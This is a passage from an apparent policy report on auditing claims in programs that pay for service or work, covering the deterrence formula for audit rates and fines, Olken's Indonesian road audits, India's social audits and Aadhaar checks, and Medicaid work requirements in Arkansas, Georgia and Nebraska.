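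Government backing threatens the check more than size does. If a city issues the credits or rewards total hours, the receiver no longer has a reason to object to a false record, even if the city has verified everybody's identity. The city then needs another way to find out whether the visits happened.

Better record-keeping doesn't resolve that question. Nanjing has a technical standard for time-bank data stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that makes past entries hard to alter (Nanjing's market regulator, *基于区块链技术的养老服务互助时间平台数据管理规范*, 2024). This should stop an official from quietly adding hours to an old account, but it would also preserve a false visit entered on the day. Location data are more useful, and the 2022 notice calls for software that compares volunteers' movements with their orders. But location data, like India's attendance photographs, show only that someone was there.

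Asking the person who received the help is still the most direct check. Hongqiao's staff collect most reviews by phone or in person because many older members struggle with the online system. An official there told Sixth Tone that speaking to people directly also helps to avoid "habitual praise". This is easy with 164 members, but Nanjing had completed more than 650,000 orders by December 2022, and a five-minute call about each would have taken one full-time employee about 30 years. Calling about a random 5% of orders would have taken about a year and a half, which a city of that size could easily afford. The callers should not work for the station that arranged the visits, and they should ask what the volunteer did before mentioning what is in the record.

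Few people will ever save the 10,000 coins needed to claim a care-home place, so Beijing could check the whole history of anyone who does. It also needs to check some records earlier, because volunteers may save for decades, and many of the people they cared for will have died by the time the volunteers claim a place.

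## Setting audit rates and penalties

The number of checks a program needs depends on how it penalizes the people it catches. If Nanjing checked a random 5 percent of visits but only took back the false hours it found, a volunteer who invented a visit would keep the credit 19 times out of 20 and lose only that credit the other time.

### When a false claim stops paying

Suppose a false claim is worth G. If nobody detects it, the claimant keeps G. If somebody does, the claimant returns G and pays a fine, F. With p as the chance of detection, the average gain from the claim is:

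(1 − p) × G − p × F

This is zero or less when p is at least G / (G + F). A fine of three times the claim therefore requires a detection rate of 25 percent, and a fine equal to the claim requires 50 percent. With no fine, detection must be certain, because any chance of keeping the money makes the claim worth trying.

An audit doesn't always detect a false claim. If auditors miss half of the false claims they examine, the program has to audit twice as many claims to catch the same number of false ones.

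| Fine | Audit rate needed if audits find every false claim | Audit rate needed if audits find half |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times the claim | 10% | 20% |
| 3 times the claim | 25% | 50% |
| Equal to the claim | 50% | 100% |
| None | 100% | No rate is high enough |

Combining very large fines with very few audits works badly when participants are poor. At the Indian job guarantee's average wage, 20 false days are worth about 5,700 rupees, and a fine of three times that would be about 17,000. That is nearly half of what a household could earn from the scheme in a year, even if it got all 125 days of work. Most households couldn't pay, and if officials collect only a third of such fines on average, the triple fine deters no better than one equal to the claim. The detection rate needed to deter false claims then goes back up to 50 percent. A heavy fine also does more harm when the auditor is wrong,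 or when a supervisor made the false entry in the worker's name.

A program can instead remove people it catches, in which case F is the future income they lose. If a participant values staying in a program at $50 a month and has two years left, removal costs them $1,200, and a detection rate of 1.7 percent is enough to deter a false claim of $20. The program does not have to collect a fine, but removal is still a severe penalty for someone with no other income.

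The condition describes a person who cares only about money and knows the odds. Many people wouldn't cheat at any audit rate, and others would stop at a lower rate than the formula requires because they fear embarrassment. The formula is best used to check whether a planned audit rate is roughly adequate or far too low.

### Auditing every road in Java

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested raising the government audit rate from about 4 percent of projects to 100 percent. The experiment covered 608 Indonesian villages, each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel, using a grant from a national program. The average project cost about $8,900, and an elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers. After the villages had fixed their budgets, Olken randomly chose some subdistricts where every village in the study learned that it would certainly be audited.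 The auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting.

To measure theft, Olken sent separate engineers to every finished road. They dug ten square holes in each to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken used these figures to estimate what each road had cost, and counted the difference between that estimate and the village's reported spending as missing expenditure. Some sand blows off trucks even when nobody steals, so the researchers also built four short test roads to measure how much material is normally lost.

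Missing spending on the roads averaged 27.7 percent in villages with the ordinary audit rate and 19.2 percent in those expecting a guaranteed audit. If the audits had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 17. The evidence is stronger when culverts and retaining walls are included, though one of Olken's estimates for the roads alone was a fall of only 4.8 percentage points. Villages that auditors visited during construction did no better than those visited only afterwards, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors ordered.

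About a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors reported a problem in 90 percent of the villages, but usually a procedural one, such as a badly kept ledger or a purchase without proper bids. These findings are embarrassing but rarely enough to prosecute anyone. In terms of the formula, the audit rate was 100 percent, but the chance of detection and punishment was much lower. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, the estimated loss was only about 6 percent, perhaps because the head could lose the job over a bad report.

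The audits also appear to have changed how officials took their share. The auditors did not check who got the paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get some of it in audited villages than in the others. That is a large difference, since only 30 percent of all households got any. Favouritism is a somewhat more likely explanation than officials trusting their relatives to work hard, because people with many other social ties, who might also be reliable workers, did not gain in the same way.

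An audit cost about $335, nearly 4 percent of the cost of the average project, and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that auditing a quarter or half of the villages might achieve most of the reduction, but this is a conjecture because the trial compared only audit rates of 4 and 100 percent. If auditing a quarter of villages prevented even half as much theft, it would save about $234 per village at an average cost of about $84.

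Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money did much less. It reduced missing wages, which workers had a personal reason to ask about, but not missing materials, which made up most of the cost. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that greater participation reduced missing spending only in villages without an audit. Villagers may leave the checking to auditors when they know an audit is coming. A program that pays for both audits and participation may get less than the sum of their separate effects.

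### Villagers check the rolls in public

Andhra Pradesh used both professional auditors and villagers in its social audits of India's job guarantee. *State led Social Audits* (Pande 2022) describes the semi-autonomous agency that the state created to run them. The agency's auditors recruit workers from the scheme in a subdistrict and train them for two days. The teams then spend about a week visiting the people listed on each village's muster rolls and inspecting the worksites. At a public hearing, they read out the complaints, villagers testify, and the accused officials can defend themselves. A presiding officer then records who was responsible for each confirmed irregularity.

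Afridi and Iversen (2014), in *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery*, put the cost of social audits at 0.5 to 1 percent of MGNREGA spending. They collected 711 audit reports for 2006 to 2010 from a sample of 300 village councils, with up to three audits per council.

Repeated audits did not reduce the number of irregularities. Complaints about labour, such as late wages and false names on the rolls, averaged 4.6 per village in the first audit and 5.2 in the third. Complaints about materials rose from 0.4 to 1.1. This increase came largely from bribes and missing purchase records, and it remained after Afridi and Iversen adjusted for trends over time and the scheme's growing expenditure. The amount of money involved in each labour complaint seems to have fallen, though the estimate is weak. The average material irregularity involved nearly three times as much money as the average labour irregularity.

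They conclude that officials moved from stealing wages to stealing through purchases, where villagers have less at stake and less idea of what things should cost. This is plausible, but the data are complaints, and the economist Dilip Mookherjee points out in a comment printed with the paper that complaints can rise even while theft falls. Villages also received audits at different times for reasons nobody recorded. Olken's engineers avoided relying on complaints by measuring every road the same way, whether or not it faced an audit.

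In the eight districts, audits up to 2013 held someone responsible for about 107,000 irregularities involving 722 million rupees. Fewer than 1 percent led to dismissal or criminal action, and 87 percent of the money had not been recovered. An official who stole 100 rupees, was certain to be caught, and returned the average share would still keep 87 rupees, so no audit rate can deter theft with punishment this weak. If the chance of being caught were one in two, officials who were caught would have to pay a further penalty of 187 rupees to cancel the expected gain.

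The auditors blamed village field assistants for most labour irregularities. Public shame may supply some of the missing deterrence for these assistants, because they live among the people at the hearing. It is less likely to deter a subdistrict official who lives elsewhere. Andhra Pradesh set up a vigilance unit in 2010 to follow up the findings. A state copying these audits should probably pay for a similar unit before it pays for a second round of hearings.

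### Officials with something to lose

A corrupt official who expects to steal a lot next year has a reason to steal less this year, to avoid losing the job. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012), in *Corruption Dynamics*, call this the golden goose effect, after the fable of the farmer who kills the goose that lays golden eggs. Suppose an official can steal $100 today with a 10 percent chance of losing the job. If the job is worth $500 in future income, both honest and dishonest, the expected loss is $50, so the theft is worth more than the risk. If the job is worth $1,500, the expected loss is $150, and the official is better off waiting.

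They tested this in Orissa, an eastern Indian state that raised the job guarantee's daily wage from 55 to 70 rupees on 1 May 2007. The raise made each invented day of work worth more to the official who recorded it. But about 30 percent of the projects paid by the amount of work completed, and those rates did not change. An official running one of these projects in May could steal no more than before, but could expect to steal more once a daily-wage project started. The golden goose effect predicts that such an official will steal less in the meantime.

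Niehaus and Sukhtankar compared official payments with what households in 215 village councils reported. After the daily wage rose, theft fell on projects whose rates had not changed. On daily-wage projects, officials invented more days of work where no other daily-wage projects were planned for the next two months, but the increase was much smaller where all the upcoming projects paid by the day. Closer supervision is an unlikely explanation, because visits from senior officials had not become noticeably more frequent. The researchers estimate that theft rose 64 percent less than it would have after a temporary wage increase. They warn that some of the underlying estimates are imprecise, so the 64 percent is best treated as a sign that the effect was large.

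Honest income can discourage theft today, just as the prospect of future theft can, without requiring a program to protect opportunities to steal. The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that paying officials more than they could earn elsewhere gives them something to lose if they are caught.

That protection disappears as a program nears its end. With two years left, a detection rate under 2 percent could deter the participant who valued the program at $50 a month from making a $20 false claim. With one month left, the rate would have to be 29 percent. A three-month pilot has little time left even at the start, so it may have more cheating than a permanent program with identical rules. Short programs can compensate by auditing more towards the end, holding back part of the payment until the final audit, or requiring a clean record to join the next program.

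A short burst of audits can overstate what permanent audits would achieve. Permanent audits reduce what a corrupt official expects to steal in future, so the official has less to lose by being fired. In Niehaus and Sukhtankar's model, they therefore reduce theft on audited work by less than a one-off crackdown would, and increase theft on unaudited work. Olken's villages faced a single round of announced audits. The same audit rate might achieve less as a permanent policy, especially if officials got to know the auditors well enough to bribe them.

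### Choosing which claims to audit

Programs commonly select claims at random, by risk, or by a fixed quota. Quotas are easy to write into a rule, but they often don't specify who checks or how well. The job guarantee's guidelines required subdistrict officials to check every project, district officials 10 percent and state officials 2 percent. Yet in the Orissa study, before the wage rise, the government was spending about four dollars for every dollar that reached workers. Officials who can choose which projects to check can fill their quota with ones that are nearby, finished or run by friends.

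Random selection gives everyone the same chance of being audited, and no one can predict who will be chosen. It also gives an unbiased estimate of how common false claims are. But most of the budget goes to auditing people who have done nothing wrong.

Risk-based selection concentrates audits on claims that are more likely to be false or would cost more if they were. When fines are capped, there is another reason to audit large claims more often: deterring larger false claims requires a higher detection rate. If the maximum fine is $100, a program can deter a false $50 claim with a 33 percent detection rate, but needs 75 percent for a false $300 claim.

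Suppose a program receives 1,000 claims a month and can audit 100. It considers 100 of the claims high-risk, and 20 percent of those are false. Of the other 900, 2 percent are false. If every audit is accurate, auditing 100 claims at random will find about four false ones, while auditing all the high-risk claims will find 20.

The second policy looks five times as good, but it provides no information about the other 900 claims. The people who file those claims will eventually notice that nobody checks them. If their false claims rise from 2 to 10 percent, the program will pay 90 false claims a month and detect none of them. Its risk-prediction software won't detect the increase either, because all its new training cases come from the group it already rated as high risk.

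The program could spend 80 audits a month on high-risk claims and 20 on a random selection of the rest. It would then find about 16 false claims a month instead of 20. Over six months, it would check 120 claims from the supposedly safe group and expect to find two or three false ones if nothing had changed, but 12 if the rate had risen to 10 percent, which is a clear enough difference to act on. One month's 20 audits would be too few, since the program would often find no false claims at the old rate and only about two at the new one.

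The random audits are also the right ones for estimating fraud in the safe group. Applying the 20 percent fraud rate found among high-risk claims to the whole program would overstate the program's true rate of 3.8 percent more than fivefold.

### What health programs do, and what it costs

Some governments and donors pay clinics for each service they record, such as a vaccination or an attended birth. Like the certifiers of volunteer hours, the clinics keep the record that determines payment. *Verification of Performance in Result-Based Financing* describes Burundi's program, which checks the number of services every month and their technical quality every quarter. Twice a year, the program also traces patients to their homes, which can reveal patients the clinic made up.

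The people who do this checking may also be careless or corrupt, so some programs pay another body to repeat part of it. *Counter-verification in performance-based financing* examined this practice in Côte d'Ivoire using 14 quarterly reports dated between late 2016 and late 2023. That period contains 28 quarters, so unless the study missed some reports, at most half the quarters have one. A second check can't keep the first checkers honest if programs often skip it or don't file the results.

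Health programs have documented their verification methods better than their verification costs. *Verification in Results-Based Financing for Health* compares Afghanistan, Argentina, Burundi, Panama, Rwanda and the United Kingdom, and finds little evidence on how the choice of method affects the results. It uses staff effort as a proxy for cost, so it is hard to tell what share of a health budget is spent on verification. In Benin, the World Bank and the Belgian development agency supported different versions of results-based payments. *Performance-Based Financing to Strengthen the Health System in Benin*, by Paul, Dramé and colleagues, treats cost-effectiveness as one criterion for judging the Belgian version.

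In other programs, verification costs range from 1 percent of spending or less for Andhra Pradesh's social audits to 78 cents per dollar paid to landowners in Uganda's forest trial. The share depends heavily on the size of each payment. If a clinic earns $4 for a vaccination and tracing a patient costs $12, tracing 10 percent of patients adds $1.20 per payment. Tracing half of them would add $6, which is more than the payment itself.

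A payer that deals with organisations can avoid this problem by applying the error rate in a sample to the whole bill. Suppose a clinic submits 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, and the payer traces 100 patients. It will find about five false claims, and if it deducts only those, the clinic keeps the money for the other 45. Deducting 5 percent of the whole bill takes back, on average, everything the clinic gained by cheating, and even a small additional fine then makes cheating a loss. A larger sample makes the deduction more accurate but isn't needed to remove the average gain.

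This method suits a clinic, a charity or a university with hundreds of claims. It would be unfair to workers on a muster roll, because some would lose wages for other people's false entries. The method also needs an appeals process, because auditors can mistake a patient who has moved away for one who never existed.

### A procedure for setting the rate

The example here is a city that pays volunteers $20 for each visit to an older person and receives 1,000 claims a week.

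1. Estimate what a false claim is worth and who receives the money. Here G is $20, and it goes to the volunteer.
2. Estimate the penalty the city will really collect, using past cases instead of the rulebook. If people who are caught lose an average of two later payments, F is $40.
3. Find out how many false claims an audit detects by having a different team recheck some of the same claims more thoroughly. Suppose a phone call to the older person exposes four in five.
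4. Divide G / (G + F) by that share. One-third divided by 0.8 is about 42 percent, or 417 calls a week. At $2 a call, this costs about $830, or 4 percent of the $20,000 the city pays out.
5. If the rate is unaffordable or above 100 percent, change the terms before giving up on deterrence. Raising the average penalty to four lost payments would reduce the rate to 25 percent. Improving the audit or making each payment smaller would also help. For poor participants, these are usually better than a fine they can't pay.
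6. Reserve perhaps a fifth of the audits for random selection among the claims that look safe, and direct the rest by risk. Someone outside the office under audit should make the selection.
7. Tell participants the audit rate and the penalty, then apply the penalty every time. People can't be deterred by a risk they don't know about or have learned to ignore.
8. After a few months, use the random audits to see whether false claims have become less common, and look at whatever the audits don't cover. In Java, that would have meant asking who got the jobs.

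## What checking costs, and whom it shuts out

A program can easily budget for a $2 phone call to confirm a volunteer's visit, but checks also burden people who never cheated. They spend time proving what they did, lose payments when a check goes wrong, and may become less willing to help. Measurement burden is the total of these burdens and the administrator's costs. A program that counts only its own costs can end up with checks that do more harm than the fraud.

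### 45,000 false claims and 28,500 honest ones

Suppose a program has one million participants who each file one claim, and 5 percent of the claims are false. A check catches 90 percent of the false claims and wrongly flags 3 percent of the true ones. It rejects 45,000 of the 50,000 false claims and 28,500 of the 950,000 true ones, so nearly two in five of the people refused had filed true claims.

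| Share of claims that are false | False claims stopped | True claims stopped | True claims stopped per 100 false ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 27,000 | 30 |
| 5% | 45,000 | 28,500 | 63 |
| 2% | 18,000 | 29,400 | 163 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 29,700 | 330 |

The check is equally accurate in every row. As gaming becomes rarer, the check catches fewer false claims but flags about as many honest people by mistake. Below a fraud rate of about 3.2 percent, it stops more true claims than false ones.

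This ratio leaves out deterrence. If 5 percent of claims would be false without the check, and fear of being caught cuts that to 1 percent, the program pays 1,000 false claims instead of 50,000. The bottom row describes this program, and its ratio makes the check look very bad because it doesn't count the false claims that were never made. Whether the reduction justifies refusing 29,700 honest people depends on what they lose, since losing a $20 voucher is annoying but losing health insurance can be dangerous.

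Budget figures can hide the problem when they count unpaid honest claims as savings. If each payment in the original example is $100, the administrator can report savings of $7.35 million, including $2.85 million the program owed to honest claimants.

More frequent checks wrongly flag more honest participants. If mistakes are independent, a check with a 3 percent error rate will flag about 6 percent of honest participants at least once a year when it is run twice a year, and 31 percent when it is run monthly. In practice the same people often fail repeatedly, such as a labourer whose worn fingertips a scanner can't read, so fewer people lose payments but each of them loses much more.

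Reviewing flagged claims before refusing them helps a lot. Suppose staff phone everyone the check flags, clear 80 percent of the honest claimants, and mistakenly clear 10 percent of the false ones. The program then refuses 40,500 false claims and 5,700 true ones. The 73,500 reviews cost $1.47 million at $20 each, less than the $2.28 million that honest claimants receive because of them.

### Arkansas and Georgia

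The best-known evidence on making people prove their hours comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes. In June 2018, Arkansas began requiring some adults to report 80 hours a month of work, service, study or similar activity, starting with those aged 30 to 49. At first they could report only through a website, which was offline every night. Anyone who failed to meet the requirement for three months lost coverage for the rest of the calendar year. More than 18,000 people, about a quarter of those subject to the requirement, lost coverage before a federal judge blocked it in March 2019.

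Benjamin Sommers, a health economist at Harvard, and his colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other southern states by telephone. The share of Arkansans aged 30 to 49 without insurance rose from 10.5 percent in 2016 to 14.5 percent in 2018, and the researchers found no increase in employment. More than 95 percent of the people the policy targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt, and a third had heard nothing about the policy.

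These figures imply that most of the people who lost coverage should have kept it. If at most 5 percent of the group failed to qualify and about 25 percent lost coverage, at least four in five of those who lost it still qualified. The calculation is rough because it combines a survey with the state's records, and some people may have left for other reasons. But the survey would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

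The survey is weaker evidence on employment. The requirement lasted less than a year, and a small rise in work among the few people who weren't already working would be hard to detect in a telephone survey. Still, when almost everyone already complies, even a very effective requirement can't raise employment much.

Georgia used a similar requirement to decide who could join. Its Pathways program opened in July 2023 to poor adults who had not been eligible for Medicaid, provided they could show 80 hours a month of qualifying activity. About 4,300 people enrolled in the first year, far fewer than the state had forecast, and enrolment was still under 10,000 two years after the launch. A count of cancellations would not include people who gave up on the application, because they never had coverage.

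The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported in 2025 that Georgia had spent about $54 million to administer Pathways and about $26 million on medical care. Much of the administrative money went on setting up computer systems, so administration's share of spending should fall over time as more people enrol. But enrolment is low partly because of the requirement that made those systems necessary. In 2025 Georgia asked to switch from monthly to yearly reporting.

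### What counts as service under the 2026 rule

A 2025 law extends the requirement to most of the country from January 2027. It will apply to many adults aged 19 to 64 in 43 states and the District of Columbia, according to *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026), a fact sheet from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. They can qualify through 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work program, or by combining these with part-time study. They also qualify if they study at least half-time or have a monthly income of at least $580, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. Parents of children under 14, people who are medically frail and several other groups are exempt.

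In the full rule, CMS (2026) defines community service as unpaid work that directly benefits the community and is done in a structured program under a public or nonprofit organisation. Delivering meals for a charity counts, but helping a friend move house does not, unless an organisation offers that help more widely. The host organisation must oversee the work and keep a record of the activity, its dates and hours, and the name of someone who can confirm them.

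A large food bank may already keep records of its volunteers' hours. If 200 volunteers each needed proof every month and each form took ten minutes, the paperwork would take about 33 hours of staff time a month. An informal group that shares food among neighbours may have no way of tracking hours, in which case its volunteers' time doesn't count as service.

The rule gives credit for some help that people provide outside an organisation. Someone who spends 55 hours a month looking after a disabled neighbour can count those hours as unpaid work and needs only 25 more. An unpaid internship at a private firm can also count as work, even if it does not benefit the community.

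Court-ordered service also counts towards the 80 hours. This is fair to people who do the work, and it spares them from serving twice. But it makes a false timesheet more valuable, because the same signature could satisfy a judge and preserve someone's health insurance. The rule relies on the host organisation's contact person to confirm the hours, and in the Texas case that person was allegedly selling them.

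### Why the volunteer has more to prove than the worker

Under the rule, states must try to confirm people's status from information officials can already get, including wage records, food-assistance files and the past year's medical claims, before asking them for documents. When deciding whether to connect to another data source, states must consider both ineligible people who might get coverage and eligible people who might lose it.

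A program meant to encourage service can make paid work much easier to prove, because existing data cover wages much better than volunteering. Someone who earns $20 an hour reaches $580 after 29 hours, and the state can see the income in its files. A volunteer has to complete 80 hours, and no payroll system records them. CMS encourages states to exchange data with host organisations but accepts that this will often be impractical.

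The income test is also a loose measure of personal effort. It counts household income, including some that nobody earned by working, so a person who did nothing all month can pass because a spouse earned $650. CMS chose this measure partly because Medicaid already uses it to decide who is poor enough to qualify. The test does, however, spare many people from filling in forms.

Part-time students face a threshold like the one for AmeriCorps awards. The rule converts each college credit into 12.99 hours a month, so six credits come to 77.94 hours. A student whose college classes six credits as less than half-time must therefore document about two hours of another activity to reach 80. When a state has no record of someone's hours, it can also convert low earnings into hours. An income of $380 counts as 52 hours, which leaves the person 28 hours short.

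Until the end of 2027, states may accept a participant's own account when their data are inconclusive. From January 2028, they must generally require documents if the person can reasonably get them. Before CMS issued the rule, 29 of the 43 states planned to accept participants' own accounts, nine were considering it and five didn't want to, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2026), a research group that opposes the requirement. CMS expects requiring documents to impose little burden in most cases.

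### First results from Nebraska

Nebraska applied its Medicaid work requirement to new applicants from 1 May 2026 and to existing members from 1 July. Its Medicaid director, Drew Gonshorowski, said the state could check 74 percent of people automatically from income and health data (Becker's Payer Issues, *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*). He estimated that about 200 people had lost coverage after the first round of checks on 1 August.

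By the end of September, at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or failed to get it, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026). Among members who lost coverage at renewal, 92 percent had not supplied information the state requested. The state turned away another 4,434 applicants for "any other reason", which may include trouble with the paperwork, so the true total could be anywhere from about 1,100 to 5,500.

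The figures also show how much a program can verify with existing data. Of 2,449 members who kept coverage because of a qualifying activity, 97 percent met the income test, so very few kept it by proving hours of service or study. Perhaps few members volunteer enough hours to qualify, or those who do also have enough income to pass without reporting those hours. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

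A missing form doesn't prove that the state cut off someone who qualified. Some people who aren't working may ignore the letter because they expect to fail, and others may have moved or found insurance through a job. People also lost coverage over paperwork before the requirement. KFF, a health research organisation, reports in *A Closer Look at Nebraska* that 53 percent of those who lost Medicaid in the state in September 2025 did so because they hadn't completed the renewal process. That figure and the 92 percent cover different groups, so the gap between them is only a rough sign of what the new requirement added.

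Most of those 92 percent probably weren't idle, though. About two-thirds of Nebraska's non-elderly, non-disabled adult enrollees were already working or studying in early 2026, according to KFF figures reported by Good Morning America, and many others are exempt. In the first results, 61 percent of people who kept their coverage did so through an exemption, mostly because they were parents or medically frail.

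Exemptions can fail when someone's health changes quickly. Eli McCreary, a 64-year-old in Omaha, had recently learned he had kidney cancer when a hospital told him he was no longer insured and would have to pay to keep his appointments. A call-centre worker said he had not met the work requirement, according to NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026). Medical claims can identify people with serious illnesses, but they are least likely to include the newest diagnoses, for which treatment may be most urgent.

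*Nebraska Rushed Medicaid Work Rules* (Pradhan, 2026) reports that Nebraska budgeted $8.2 million for contractors to carry out the new federal Medicaid changes. That covers more than the work requirement, so dividing it by the number of people removed would be misleading. Still, the checks cost a small state millions, not including the time spent by Medicaid members, clinics and charities.

On 13 November, CMS allowed states to run the checks until the end of June 2027 without refusing or removing anyone solely for failing the requirement. Galewitz (2026) reports in *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* that states have until 11 December to decide whether to enforce the requirement from January anyway. Arkansas had already planned to start in July 2026 without removing people until federal law required it, according to the advocacy group Families USA.

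A trial run is a good way to introduce any check. A state can find out how many people its system would have removed, ask a sample of them what they were doing, and correct the system before anyone loses insurance because of an error. The benefit depends on states following up with the people they flag. A trial run that only counts the flags would produce a larger version of Nebraska's table, with the same uncertainty about who belonged in it.

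### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

Medicaid's checks remove people who can't document their activity. In India, identity checks have also shut out people who only had to prove who they were. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, who studied the smartcards in Andhra Pradesh, later ran a randomized trial in Jharkhand, a poor eastern state, in areas with about 15 million people entitled to subsidised grain.

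Households collect the grain from local shops, whose owners had long kept some of it to sell elsewhere. The state gave shops a machine that checked a customer's fingerprint against Aadhaar, India's national identity database. Some areas began requiring this check before others, so the researchers could compare what households received with and without it.

Fingerprint checks alone did not reduce theft. Most of it came from shopkeepers giving genuine customers less than their full ration, which an identity check doesn't detect. Collecting rations became slightly more costly for the average household. Households that had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, about 23 percent of the total, received 10 percent less on average, and some received nothing.

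The state then used the machines' records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. If a shop had received 100 sacks and recorded sales of 80, officials assumed that 20 remained and sent only 80 the next month. This worked if the owner really had 20 sacks left, but many owners had already sold the missing grain and passed the shortage on to their customers.

Theft fell sharply after this change, but so did the rations that families received. The researchers estimate that between about a fifth and a third of the reduction in grain came out of households' rations, and the rest had previously gone missing. The second reform was not assigned by lottery, so other events could have affected these figures. They are still more informative than a government report of grain saved, which would count both the prevented theft and the rations lost by hungry families as success.

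Similar checks in Andhra Pradesh had benefited workers, and those without a smartcard could still collect their wages. In Jharkhand, the new check added a step for honest customers and at first did little to stop the kind of theft they faced. Before buying the machines, a designer should therefore find out how the cheating works and decide what happens when a genuine person fails the check.

### Fifty-two million deleted names

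India's rural job guarantee went through a similar change as the government moved towards paying all wages through Aadhaar. Officials had to link each worker's job card to an Aadhaar number. In 2022-23, they deleted about 52 million workers from the scheme's records, up from about 15 million the year before.

The Ministry of Rural Development told parliament that officials had removed fake and duplicate cards, people who had died or moved away permanently, and people no longer willing to work. It said updating the list was a regular task for the states and denied that a missing Aadhaar link was a reason for deletion. Some of this explanation is surely right, because a list of hundreds of millions of names that has grown since 2006 will contain many duplicates and people who have died, and removing them harms no one entitled to work.

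Critics, including researchers at LibTech India, argued that local officials deleted genuine workers to meet targets for linking cards. Suppose a village has 100 workers and 80 have linked their cards. An official who deletes 15 of the other 20 raises the linking rate from 80 to 94 percent without linking anybody. The people who run the check are then gaming it, and a ministry watching the linking rate would mistake the deletions for progress.

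The total of 52 million doesn't show how many deletions were mistakes. "Not willing to work" is the most doubtful of the ministry's reasons, because someone who hasn't worked in the scheme for two years may have found a better job, or asked for work and never received it. Deleted workers also don't appear in the wage data, whereas workers who go unpaid because a photograph failed to upload are still listed on a muster roll. Officials could have avoided much of the dispute by reading the names aloud at a village assembly before deleting them, since neighbours know who has died.

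### Can payment and control make people less willing?

Checks may discourage even the people who pass them. A volunteer who has always visited an elderly neighbour may resent having to photograph the visit, or may come to see it as a poorly paid job. Economists call it motivation crowding when a payment or a control displaces some of the willingness people already had.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effect of control in a laboratory game. One player had 120 points and could give some of them to a second player, who received double the amount given. The second player could either impose a minimum gift or leave the choice free. Givers gave about 17.5 points on average when the minimum was 10, and about 23 when the choice was free. Many people evidently took the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave less in response.

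In later repetitions, Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also found that control put some people off, but usually not enough to outweigh its benefits. In Falk and Kosfeld's own experiment, people gave almost as much with a tougher minimum of 20 as with no minimum, partly because the minimum stopped the least generous from giving nothing. A weak check can therefore be the worst choice, because it offends willing people without constraining the others.

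In a well-known field study in Haifa, Israel, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini persuaded several day-care centres to fine parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare. The study covered only ten centres and a small fine, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a fine large enough to hurt. It is still a good reason to avoid charging volunteers a token amount for missed shifts.

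Evidence on payment is just as mixed. In a Swedish experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, 52 percent of women offered nothing agreed to a health check to become blood donors, compared with 30 percent of those offered about $7. When women could give the money to charity, 53 percent agreed. Men's answers did not change noticeably. Lacetera and colleagues found that rewards at American Red Cross drives increased donations, though some donors came from other drives. The results may differ because agreeing to become a donor depends more on self-image, while turning up on a particular day depends more on convenience.

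Years after the payments had ended, Tobias Vorlaufer and colleagues returned to the forest owners in the Ugandan trial by Jayachandran and colleagues and found no sign that the program had crowded out people's willingness to protect the environment. This is stronger evidence for a program designer than most laboratory games provide, because it comes from a randomized trial with real payments and regular inspections. But the program lasted only two years, and people who sell timber may think about money differently from people who sit with the dying.

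Checks can also keep people willing to help. In a laboratory experiment, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr found that about half of their participants would contribute more to a common fund if others did. Such people may stop helping if they see cheats go unpunished, so an audit that catches a neighbour's invented hours can give them a reason to keep recording their own honestly.

In a field experiment at an American telephone fundraising company, Daniel Nagin and colleagues varied how often callers appeared to get caught recording pledges that donors had never made. Some callers cheated more when the risk seemed to fall, but many did not. Those who thought the company treated them badly were more likely to take advantage. A program that treats people decently may therefore need fewer audits, though it would be unwise to abandon them on this evidence.

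In experiments that began around 2017, Dutch cities released some welfare recipients from duties such as applying for jobs, while others remained under the ordinary rules. In one experiment, recipients with fewer obligations were more socially and economically active. This is encouraging for programs that want people to volunteer or care for relatives, because documenting job applications takes time away from both. But recipients had generally volunteered for the experiments, and effects on moves into paid work were mostly too small to distinguish from zero. The results suggest that many people will stay active with less supervision, at least if they were willing to join a trial, but they don't show that a program could pay for hours of service without checking any of them.

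### The case for strict checks

Programs that pay for prosocial activity depend on taxpayers who don't receive the money. If those taxpayers believe that many recipients are cheating, they may vote to end the program, and its honest participants will then lose far more than they would have lost to a few errors in checking. Supporters of a participation income, which would pay people for socially useful activity, rely partly on the same argument.

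Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the US House, defended the Medicaid requirement as "common sense" and said 20 hours a week of work or volunteering was not too much to ask of healthy young men, according to Good Morning America. CMS says that work and service can improve health and reduce isolation, and that the requirement will protect Medicaid for the people who need it most. Supporters expect it to save the federal government $325 billion over ten years, according to Tradeoffs (2026), a health policy news organisation.

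In KFF polling in 2025, about two-thirds of American adults supported the requirement. Support fell to about a third when interviewers added that most people on Medicaid already work and that many would risk losing coverage over paperwork. People seem to want recipients to contribute, but many object when people who do contribute lose their insurance anyway. Johnson's argument is about whether 80 hours is a reasonable demand, but most of the documented coverage losses in Arkansas and Nebraska happened because people failed to prove something to the state.

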